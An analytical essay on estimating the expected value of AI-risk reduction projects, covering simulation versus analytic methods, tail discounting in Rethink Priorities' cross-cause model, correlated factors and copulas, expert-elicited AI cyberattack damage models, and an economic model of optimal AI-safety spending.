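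Estimating the average takes even more samples when an effect is rare and can be good or bad. Suppose that a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mattering, that it does harm in a quarter of those cases, and that the value of the future has a sigma of 2. With these illustrative numbers, getting the error down to about 10% takes around 2.2 billion samples, even though the sigma is fairly moderate.

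The commenter who suggested the 1 in 100,000 figure also proposed a remedy, which is to split the model. Use all 150,000 samples to estimate the value of avoiding extinction, calculate the project's effect on the probability of extinction separately, and multiply the two. If they are independent, which the 2023 model assumed for all its inputs, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

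expected value = (chance of preventing extinction − chance of causing it) × mean value of the future

In the illustration, the bracket is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in 100,000, which can be calculated without simulation. Estimating the mean value of the future to within about 10% then takes 5,400 draws instead of 2.2 billion. The bracket also fixes the sign of the result. The result still depends on the tail of the distribution for the future, which the estimator had to assume, but random sampling no longer adds noise.

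### Calculating the answer instead

Another commenter asked why the model used simulation. If cost-effectiveness is a lognormal quantity times a normal one, divided by one with a beta distribution (a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1), one can derive the full distribution of the result mathematically or compute it by numerical integration. Either method would be more accurate than simulation, and perhaps faster.

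For the mean alone, this case is easy. If the factors are independent, the answer is the mean of the first, times the mean of the second, times the mean of one over the third. For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the mean of one over the quantity is

(a + b − 1) / (a − 1)

With a = 2 and b = 8, the quantity has a mean of 0.2, and the mean of its inverse is 9, not the 5 you get by dividing 1 by 0.2. If a is 1 or less, the mean of the inverse is infinite, because too many draws land near zero. A simulation would still give a finite number every time, so no number of samples can reliably show that the mean is infinite, but the formula does.

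Shiller defended simulation for its flexibility, since an analytic method fails entirely once someone adds a feature it cannot handle. The model split the future into eras with different annual risks of extinction and distinguished extinction from smaller catastrophes, and both features seemed hard to treat analytically. The commenter thought the eras should be manageable, because the calculation could be done piece by piece. Rethink Priorities was already adding more direct calculations where it could, and planned to let users choose more samples, up to billions.

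Both were right about part of the model. The probability that a project prevents extinction is just a few factors multiplied together, which is easy to do by hand, and simulating it wastes nearly all the samples. The number of people who will ever live depends on eras, speeds and start dates that interact, so simulation saves a lot of work there. Calculating the first part by hand and simulating the second gets most of the benefit of both methods.

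Michael Dickens, a contractor who had helped build the model, had raised the same question during development, but the team lacked the time to write good numerical integration. After the launch, Dickens wrote it anyway, as an extension of Squigglepy, the software library the model used. The analytic shortcuts were fairly easy, but the numerical methods were much harder because a tool that accepts any distribution must handle many special cases. The code passed a wide range of tests, but Dickens never tried running the full model on it. Much of the model's code was written for distributions stored as lists of random samples, so converting it would have taken a long time.

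Dickens had solved an earlier version of the problem for *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016), a spreadsheet that shrank noisy estimates towards a prior. The spreadsheet had to add up the area under curves that stretch to about 10^75. The usual method divides the range into strips of equal width. With 1,000 strips, each is 10^72 wide, and nearly all of the probability falls inside the first one. Dickens instead made each strip 1.25 times as wide as the one before, so about 770 strips cover the range from 1 to 10^75. On a Pareto curve with a known answer, this method was accurate to within 0.1%.

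These strips have equal widths on a logarithmic scale, which suits lognormal quantities. In the six-factor project with hundredfold intervals, a step of 1.25 is about a fifteenth of a standard deviation, so even the top 1 in 3,300 draws have their own strips. To combine two distributions, the program pairs every strip of one with every strip of the other. Dickens used this method for sums, which took about five seconds per distribution, and it also works for products. Multiplying six factors takes five rounds of about 600,000 pairs each. That is fewer operations than drawing six random factors 13 million times, and it gives the same answer every time.

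None of this protects against a wrong input. The 2016 spreadsheet at first ranked efforts to spread good values among AI researchers ahead of every other option by a factor of 10 or more. Dickens then found an arithmetic error that had put the underlying estimate off by several orders of magnitude, and after the correction this work looked slightly worse than AI safety research.

### Discounting the tail in the 2026 model

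Rethink Priorities has published a newer cross-cause model, which it uses for its own grant-making fund and for a donor quiz called Donor Compass. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness from thousands to millions of simulations. Users can also choose to give less weight to the highest outcomes. Under the "upside sceptical" setting, outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile get full weight. Beyond that, the weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th.

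For the six-factor project with lognormal factors, a hard cut-off at the 97.5th percentile would remove about 40% of the mean with tenfold intervals and 93% with uncapped hundredfold ones. The effect on real funds is larger still. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* scores several funds for a donor who values only human lives and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of their full weight:

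| Fund | Ordinary expected value | Upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear risk | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell's score falls by about 1%, because its top outcomes are close to its typical ones. The scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds become negative. The AI fund's negative score is about 25 times the size of its ordinary expected value, which must therefore be a small difference between two huge numbers. In units of 10^30, the top of the distribution contributes about 28 and everything below it about −27. A change of a few per cent in either could reverse the sign.

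Rethink Priorities says the scores are negative because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. Another possible explanation is that the setting discounts rare benefits while rare harms keep their full weight. For example, the earlier project with a mean of 8 microdooms has a 0.6% chance of removing 2,000 and a 0.2% chance of adding 2,000. By far its most likely outcome is no effect, but it scores about −4 under this setting because all of its benefits lie above the 99.4th percentile, where the weights are below 0.3%. Any project that usually does nothing, helps less than 1% of the time and occasionally backfires will get a negative score, even if it helps three times as often as it harms.

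Someone might still want to distrust the top of the distribution more than the bottom, for example because estimators have a motive to exaggerate benefits. But a negative score that reflects this distrust is weak evidence that the fund does harm. Rethink Priorities describes the 97.5% threshold as a judgement call and says a different one would have produced different results.

The time horizon is a second choice of this kind. The model's last period begins 500 years from now and has no end, although Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* divides that period's total by 2,000 years to get yearly figures. Under some of the model's worldviews, only about the next 100 years count, so for a donor who accepts that cut-off, there is again a limit on how much the future can count.

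## How do correlated factors change the result?

Nearly all the formulas and simulations so far have treated the factors as independent. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between events, but as most people write them, they leave out dependence between the estimator's errors about how likely those events are. Dependence between the errors can change the answer by much more.

### Events that depend on each other

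Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four ways to survive AI:

1. A technical barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment works, so extremely powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy us.
4. Oversight works, so people can detect and disable the systems that would destroy us.

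Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Grossi accepts the formula but disputes its last 50%, the chance that oversight works. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if some of it is aligned. If half of the 50% comes from such methods, only 25% is left once alignment has failed. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the original estimate (the paper puts the increase at roughly 33%). A research ban, a third form of oversight, has also failed by this stage. If the 50% is split equally among the three forms, 16.7% is left and the probability of catastrophe is 10.4%.

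These numbers are not quite consistent. If alignment has a 50% chance of success and always makes AI-based oversight work, then AI-based oversight alone has a 50% chance of working. That accounts for the full 50% assigned to oversight, so oversight would never work when alignment fails, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12.5%. The exact figure is not very reliable, but the direction is right.

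Failed attempts can also affect later steps. In another of Grossi's scenarios, a partly successful ban dries up research funding while AI keeps improving itself, so control methods are out of date when people need them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who learn from the failure of their first 100 phishing emails. A model that treats every attempt as independent therefore underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

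In all these cases, it is enough to estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, such as the probability that oversight works if alignment has failed.

### Errors that depend on each other

Suppose the estimator is unsure of the answers to those questions, and each of the six conditional probabilities in a chain is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each probability then has a mean of 50%. If the six are independent, their product has a mean of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

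But perhaps a single unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, makes all six 10% or all six 90%. The mean is then

(0.1⁶ + 0.9⁶) / 2 = 26.6%

The expected product of the six factors is 17 times as large when they are perfectly correlated as when they are independent, although each factor has the same distribution in both cases. The difference comes mostly from the case in which all six are 90% and their product is 53%. The probability of that case is 1 in 64 if the factors are independent and 1 in 2 if they are perfectly correlated.

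Conditional probabilities can give the right answer here only if the estimator updates their beliefs about the unknown fact at every step. After the first step happens, the 90% case is nine times as likely as the 10% case, so the probability of the second step is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
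| 3 | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 26.6% |

When people estimate in their heads, few of them adjust the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Yudkowsky criticized forecasts with many stages for this reason. A simulation that draws each factor independently cannot make this adjustment, because a high draw for the first step has no effect on the second.

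### The correction for two factors

The covariance of two factors X and Y is the mean of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y). It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance

The covariance equals ρ × s_X × s_Y, where s_X and s_Y are the standard deviations and ρ (rho) is the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. So

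mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y × (1 + ρ × (s_X / mean of X) × (s_Y / mean of Y))

In an earlier example, the probability of catastrophe was equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 24%, and the chance of adoption was equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The mean product was 2%. If adoption is as high as possible whenever the risk is high, the mean rises to 2.8%. If adoption is as low as possible whenever the risk is high, perhaps because reckless developers both cause the risk and ignore the research, the mean falls to 1.2%.

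The correction is small when either factor has little uncertainty. If each factor's standard deviation is a tenth of its mean, even a perfect correlation adds only 1%.

### Correlated lognormal factors

With more than two factors, covariances between pairs are generally not enough to find the mean of the product. Lognormal factors are a convenient exception, provided that their logarithms jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution. The median of the product is still the product of the medians, and the combined sigma has an extra term:

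σ² = sum of σᵢ² + 2 × sum over all pairs of ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of factors i and j. The mean is still the median times e^(σ²/2). If n factors all have the same sigma, s, and every pair has the same correlation, the formula becomes

σ² = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For six factors, a correlation of 0.2 therefore doubles the variance. The table applies this to the invented research project, whose guesses multiply to 8 microdooms. Each guess is taken as the median for its factor, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of ten.

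| Correlation between every pair | Sigma of the product | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.21 | 8 | 17 | 59 |
| 0 | 1.71 | 8 | 35 | 134 |
| 0.2 | 2.42 | 8 | 150 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 3.21 | 8 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 4.20 | 8 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

Capping every factor at 100%, as before, lowers the mean from 150 to about 130 at a correlation of 0.2 and from 54,000 to about 4,800 at a correlation of 1.

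Correlation changes the result even when each guess is a mean. It multiplies the product of the means by e raised to the sum of ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all pairs of factors. Six factors have 15 pairs, so even a weak correlation of 0.2 between them multiplies the estimate by 4.3, raising the project's 8 microdooms to about 35.

### Two forecasters who disagree about everything

A commenter objected that Froolow's method treats one person's answers as unrelated to each other, and gave an example with two invented forecasters. One gives 10% for each of the six steps, which multiplies to one in a million. The other gives 99% for each, which multiplies to 94%. If they are equally credible, the average of their final answers is 47%. The commenter contrasted this with the 0.4% that results from using a geometric mean or splitting the risk into stages.

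Those are two separate changes, and each lowers the answer:

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each forecaster's six answers together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Pick a forecaster at random for each step | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The 0.4% is the geometric mean of odds of the two final answers, with no mixing of steps. Mixing the steps and taking the simple mean gives 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Mixing alone cuts the estimate by a factor of 18, and changing the average alone cuts it by about 118.

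Keeping each forecaster's answers together amounts to assuming that one of the two is right about every step, while mixing them amounts to assuming that each is probably right about two to four. The commenter thought the first assumption was closer to the truth, because people who differ this much usually disagree about how the world works. Someone who found the second forecaster wrong about the first step should also trust that forecaster less about the other steps.

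Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method. The essay had already listed correlation as a weakness, noting that AGI might come from emulating human brains, in which case alignment might also be easy. But Froolow knew of no published argument that any two steps were strongly correlated, and thought 0.4% was the better summary of the two forecasters' estimates. Froolow objected that the simple mean treats one in a million as if it were about 1%.

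The average barely depends on the first forecaster's answer, which is harmless for a funder. Changing that answer from one in a million to 1% raises the average only from 47.1% to 47.6%. The second forecaster's answer is about 94%, so a funder who gives that forecaster a 50% chance of being right has to put the risk at 47% or more.

### Froolow's check

Another commenter suggested a simple test. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, multiplying each respondent's own six answers should give about the same distribution as multiplying answers from random respondents. Froolow ran it:

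| | Answers from random respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing respondents' answers therefore cut the simple mean by 44% and the geometric mean by about 30%. Froolow put the distortion at around 50% and did not think it fatal when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That is fair for the claim that many synthetic estimates are low, but it is a large error in the expected value. A project that removes 1% of the risk averts 960 microdooms if we use the simple mean with mixed answers, and 1,730 if we use the simple mean without mixing.

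The 17.3% is also imprecise because it is an average of about 42 numbers, and one respondent whose answers multiply to 95% adds 2.3 percentage points. A few missing answers affect the comparison slightly.

Froolow also correlated the answers to each pair of questions and found more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about how hard alignment is. Another commenter pointed out that the correlations should be between the logarithms of the answers, because the answers are multiplied. Low answers tended to come from the same people. Only ten people gave the 19 answers below 10%, and three of them gave three or four each. If those answers had been spread at random, about 16 people would have given at least one, and probably nobody would have given three or more.

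The commenter who proposed the test thought that mixing respondents is useful if the clustering comes from habits of mind, such as general gloom, but destroys information if the clustering reflects real dependence between the steps. Keeping each respondent's answers together seems the better default, because a respondent who thinks that AI systems will be very hard to control has a reason to give high answers to several questions, and all those answers will be wrong if that belief is wrong.

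### Large risks and small chances of success

If a hidden cause makes every step towards a catastrophe more likely, the catastrophe is more likely than it would be if the steps were independent. Correlation can instead lower an estimate of risk reduction, because research may seldom work in worlds where the risk is high. The table uses two equally likely invented worlds, and each factor's average across them equals its value in the original project.

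| Factor | Control is easy | Control is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of that risk due to the failure the project studies | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the research succeeds | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that developers adopt the result | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of that failure's risk that disappears | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it in time | 10% | 30% | 20% |
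| **Microdooms averted** | **1.7** | **3.5** | **2.6** |

Multiplying the six averages gives 8 microdooms, about three times the correct mean of 2.6. The product is too high because in the easy world there is little risk to remove and other people would probably have found the solution anyway, while in the hard world the research seldom succeeds.

The size of the benefit can also be correlated with the chance of securing it. In an online discussion of existential risk, one participant criticised estimates that start from an enormous benefit, such as 10^50 simulated people, and then separately guess that the project has a 10^−10 chance of securing it, which gives an expected benefit of 10^40 people. The participant objected that larger benefits are less likely, so nobody can guess the two numbers separately.

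Suppose there are three equally likely cases, in which the benefit is 10^10, 10^30 or 10^50 lives and the chance of securing it is 10^−5, 10^−25 or 10^−45 respectively. The expected benefit is 100,000 lives in every case. Averaging the benefits and the chances separately and then multiplying gives about 10^44 lives, because this pairs the largest benefit with the largest chance.

The participant contrasted this with a charity that stuns shrimp before slaughter. The main uncertainty is how much a shrimp can feel, which is unrelated to how many shrimp the charity reaches. If the charity learns to stun twice as many per dollar, its cost-effectiveness doubles. But the participant thought that discovering the universe could hold 10^60 simulated people instead of 10^50 would hardly change the value of research on digital minds.

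The participant put the risk of human extinction over the next year at one in 100 million. The person replying accepted that someone with that estimate could reasonably set existential risk aside, subject to the debate about tiny chances of enormous outcomes, but said that most people who dismiss AI risk have no probability in mind.

The objection is right about careless guesses, but astronomical benefits are not always negligible. The participant claimed that they are under any power law, but in the earlier Pareto example this holds only if α is above 1. It also matters which probability shrinks. The chance that a safety project prevents a catastrophe in the next few decades need not depend on how many people would live afterwards. The chance that the future is so large does depend on that number, and it belongs in the distribution for the size of the future.

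The participant also noted a link between the current risk and the value of the future. Suppose that humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century. If it survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so the expected gain is

f × r × 1/r = f centuries

If the risk per century is a constant r, the expected future of human civilisation is 1/r centuries, so removing 1% of this century's risk gains one year whether r is 1% or 20%. An estimator who thinks those two values equally likely and averages r and 1/r separately gets 10.5% × 52.5 centuries × 1%, or 5.5 years, which is more than five times too high. The link between r and the length of the future disappears if the danger is confined to a short period, because that length then depends on the risk in later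 centuries.

### A correlation that could reverse the sign

Rethink Priorities warned about correlation when it released its 2023 model, which draws every input independently. If projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would expand quickly through space, the expected value of work on existential risk could become hugely negative. In an invented example, fast expansion is ten times the speed of slow expansion. The settled volume is then 1,000 times as large, so survival is worth 1 unit with slow expansion and 1,000 with fast expansion.

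| | Slow expansion | Fast expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| Value of survival | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of backfiring, if the project has any effect | 15% | 65% |

The overall chance of backfiring is 25%. If it were 25% at both speeds, the mean value of a project that has an effect would be 0.5 × 200.8, or about +100. With the chances in the table, it is about −59, because the project does more harm than good in the worlds where the future is most valuable. Multiplying the net chance of preventing extinction by the mean value of the future gives +100 in both cases, so this shortcut is reliable only if the two factors are independent.

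Rethink Priorities did not claim that such a link exists. One possible reason for it is that more powerful AI would speed up expansion and also leave less room for mistakes. In the organisation's other example, if learning that shrimp have great moral weight also made digital minds seem more likely, the comparison between shrimp welfare and runaway AI could look quite different. The model calculates some inputs from others to limit the problem. Rethink Priorities thought that, without specific proposals for the remaining links, independence might be the best available assumption.

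### Ways to put correlation into a model

**A shared variable.** The simplest method is to draw the common cause first and then let it influence the factors. For lognormal factors, each run draws one number W from the standard bell curve for the whole model and a separate number Eᵢ for each factor:

ln Xᵢ = ln mᵢ + σᵢ × (√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ)

The logarithms of any two factors then have a correlation of ρ. The table of easy and hard worlds is a cruder version of this model, in which the common cause has two possible values.

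Bayesian networks extend this to many causes. A network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the risk of a cyberattack depends on the capability of the AI model, the attacker's resources and the weakness of the target. Critics can inspect every arrow, but each arrow is a strong assumption that is hard to check. If each stage depends only on the one before, a Markov chain can model the dependence with less structure.

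Rank correlation is the correlation between two factors' ranks, meaning each value's position when that factor's values are sorted from lowest to highest. Unlike ordinary correlation, it stays the same when an estimator switches from a quantity to its logarithm. In the project with tenfold intervals, a correlation of 0.2 between logarithms corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.19. A program can draw values for each factor separately, then reorder them until the ranks have the desired correlation, which doesn't change any factor's distribution.

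**Copulas.** A copula is a function that describes how factors move together, separately from the distribution of each one. With the most common type, the normal copula, a simulation has three steps:

1. Draw correlated numbers from bell curves.
2. Convert each number to its percentile.
3. For each factor, take the value at that percentile of the factor's own distribution.

This works for any mixture of distributions, including ones that stop at 100%. The difficulty is choosing the right copula, as Touzet and colleagues note. The choice matters most for extreme values, which can determine the mean. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one factor is in its top 1%, the other has about a 13% chance of being in its top 1% too, and this chance falls towards zero for ever more extreme values. With a Student's t copula, which has fatter tails, the chance levels off at about 31% for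 the same correlation and 3 degrees of freedom. The two copulas would be hard to tell apart using data on ordinary values.

A modeller using a panel of experts can keep each expert's answers together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. They run the simulation separately for each expert and then combine the results, whereas Froolow's method mixed answers from different respondents. Keeping the answers together preserves disagreements between experts, but it does not show whether an expert's errors on different factors are correlated.

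### Asking people for correlations

Few experts could say whether the correlation between two factors is 0.2 or 0.5, but they can answer questions that imply one. The estimator might ask, "Suppose you learned that the chance of research success is at the top of your 90% interval. What would your median for adoption be now?" If both factors are lognormal with tenfold intervals, the correlation is

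ρ = 2 × log₁₀(new median / old median)

If an expert's median for adoption moves from 20% to 25%, the implied correlation is 0.19. If it moves to 36%, the implied correlation is 0.5. Another way to estimate the correlation is to ask how likely one factor is to be above its median if the other is. With a normal copula, that probability is 50% for independent factors, 56% for a correlation of 0.2 and 67% for a correlation of 0.5.

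Most people would struggle to tell 50% from 56%, but that difference across all 15 pairs multiplies the mean by 4.3. The 15 answers must also be compatible, and people who answer one pair at a time can easily give incompatible ones. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to calibrate their probabilities, using varied panels, and letting experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous summaries of the group's reasons. These steps reduce bias in general, but they do not make it easy to tell 50% from 56%.

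Asking about causes is probably more reliable. An estimator can describe two or three scenarios, such as one where AI systems are easy to control and one where they are hard to control, then assign a probability to each scenario and a value to each factor within it. With two scenarios and six factors, this takes 13 numbers instead of the 21 needed for six medians and 15 correlations, and the estimator doesn't have to judge any correlations. The estimator multiplies the factors within each scenario and averages the products, weighting each by the scenario's probability. If the factors still share uncertainty within a scenario, the estimator needs to split that scenario further.

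## What do models that carry full distributions report about AI risk?

Modellers who publish estimates of AI risk rarely ask anyone how strongly two factors are correlated, and most draw every input independently. The cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 are an exception, and their inputs come from the most elaborate expert survey.

### From experts' guesses to distributions

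Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each calculates yearly economic damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The chance of success is itself the product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack.

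They ran every model at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no real help. At the second level, attackers use the best AI of October 2025, when the leading system could solve 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. At the third, the AI can solve even the hardest tasks in Cybench and in BountyBench, a similar set based on real software flaws.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor at each of five difficulty levels, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. The other eight models rely on five simulated experts, which are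 copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as a cybersecurity expert with a particular background.

Since people who give a best guess usually report the mode, Murray and colleagues treated the best guesses as modes. They fitted a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity, such as the damage. A PERT distribution runs from a lowest value a to a highest value b, with its mode at m, and its mean is

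(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely damage is $1 million and the range runs from $0 to $20 million, the mean is $4 million. A calculation that multiplies best guesses would use $1 million instead. Both kinds of distribution have an upper limit, so a single absurdly large draw cannot dominate the mean as it could in Rethink Priorities' model. However, the mean depends on where the fitted limit falls.

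The choice of range can reverse a result. In two of the nine models, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the expected damage is lower with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. This is partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because their ranges were often much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Suppose the $1 million guess above is the baseline, and a simulated expert raises it to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $3 million. The mean falls from $4 million to about $1.4 million, although the estimate of the most likely damage has gone up. The drop in those two models is therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

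For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with the human ones. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans' distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, so at least three-quarters of the draws fell below the mean.

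The models handle correlation in two ways besides keeping each expert's answers together. Experts estimate each step of the attack assuming the previous step succeeded, and they estimate every factor at a stated level of AI capability, which makes capability a shared cause of all the factors. Neither method requires a copula. An expert who is too pessimistic about everything remains a problem, because experts varied greatly in how well they knew their own limits. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their guesses from the group's average, which ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

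### Does uncertainty grow with capability?

In almost all the models, the distribution of total damage becomes wider and flatter as AI capability rises. Some of this widening simply reflects scale. If AI doubled the damage in every run, the standard deviation would double too, but the estimate's relative precision would not change.

To remove the effect of scale in the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues also subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The human experts' tails became heavier at each level of capability. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern and were least uncertain at the middle level. So the best evidence that relative uncertainty grows comes from nine people and one model. The result is still believable, because the AI of the third level did not exist when the experts answered.

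A full distribution lets modelers say how confident they are that expected harm will exceed a given level, which a point estimate alone cannot show. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a claim of 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI system passes a certain score. A regulator could compare that claim with a limit on acceptable harm, much as aviation authorities use a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using their own numbers for decisions.

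### Which factor causes the uncertainty?

A sensitivity index measures how much one input affects a model's output. Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of the output before and after someone learns the value of one factor. Write f(y) for the probability density of total damage and f(y | x) for the density once the factor is known to equal x. The index is

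δ = ½ × average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy

It is 0 if learning the factor never changes the distribution and 1 if the factor determines the total exactly.

Suppose the damage is the product of two independent factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 10. The product is 1, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the first factor turns out to be 1, the probabilities become 50%, 50% and 0%. The total change is 50 percentage points, half of which is 25. The change is just as large if the factor is 10, so the factor's δ is 0.25. For a product of four equally uncertain lognormal factors, each has a δ of just under 0.2.

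In all nine models, knowing any single factor left most of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues concluded that the four factors contribute about equally. Their sampling method probably makes the contributions look more equal than they are. Each run takes all four factors from one expert's answers, so a high value for one factor helps identify the expert and therefore helps predict the other three factors.

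Delta is the same whether the modeller measures damage in dollars or on a logarithmic scale, but it gives the tail no special weight. If a factor affects only the worst 1% of outcomes, its delta cannot exceed 0.01, even if those outcomes account for half of the mean damage. Anyone who cares about expected damage should also check how much the mean changes when they fix each factor.

Murray and colleagues used a different measure, the Shapley value, to find which factor contributes most to the increase in damage when attackers have AI. For a product, a factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of its multiplier. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves the number of attacks per attacker unchanged, and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 and the damage per successful attack by 1.33. Total damage is then four times as high. The number of attackers accounts for 50% of the increase,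 the chance of success for 29%, and the damage per successful attack for 21%. In the real models, the largest contributor varied by type of attack, but it was never the number of attacks per attacker. On that factor, the simulated experts mentioned the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure.

### When the output is a decision

Multiplying the means of independent factors gives the mean of their product, but that shortcut fails when a model's output is a decision, such as how much to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculated the share of GDP that a country should devote each year to reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumed that the danger arrives once, after T years, and that people care only about their own lives. If the country spends a share s of GDP each year until then, the remaining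 risk is

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)

This δ₀ is unrelated to Borgonovo's index. The inputs are as follows, and every distribution is uniform.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
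| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal share is reached when another dollar of spending is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. With the baseline inputs, it is 15.8% of GDP, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The optimal share falls to zero when δ₀ is below about 0.24% and the other inputs stay at their baselines, because even the first dollar is then not worth spending.

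Jones then drew all the inputs at random 10 million times and found the optimal share for each draw. The average was 8.1%, half the baseline figure.

| Assumptions | Mean optimal share | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges above | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Also count a future generation as large as today's population | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

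The average is so much lower because the optimal share is not linear in the inputs. Jones's results for changing one input at a time show this.

| Input | Low value | High value | Average of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 0%: spend nothing | 2%: spend 23.2% | 11.6% |
| Removable share | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Share that one year's GDP eliminates | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% | 9.9% |
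| Value of a life | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% | 14.3% |

The middle value of each input gives an optimal share of 15.8%, and every average is lower. Doubling the risk does not double the optimal share, because each further dollar removes less risk and costs people more in lost consumption. In the third row, both the low and the high value reduce spending. If money achieves little, there is less reason to spend it, and if it achieves a lot, a smaller budget is enough.

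A government that doesn't know the inputs should choose the share with the highest expected welfare across all the runs, which is just under 11% with Jones's formulas and ranges. The 8.1% average is too low for this purpose because each run finds the best share for someone who knows all the inputs. Setting every input to the mean of its range gives about 14%, which is too high.

However, all of these shares appear to be too high because of how the model counts costs. At the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 to each person at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars, which reduce risk the most, return only about 40 cents each. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, to reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

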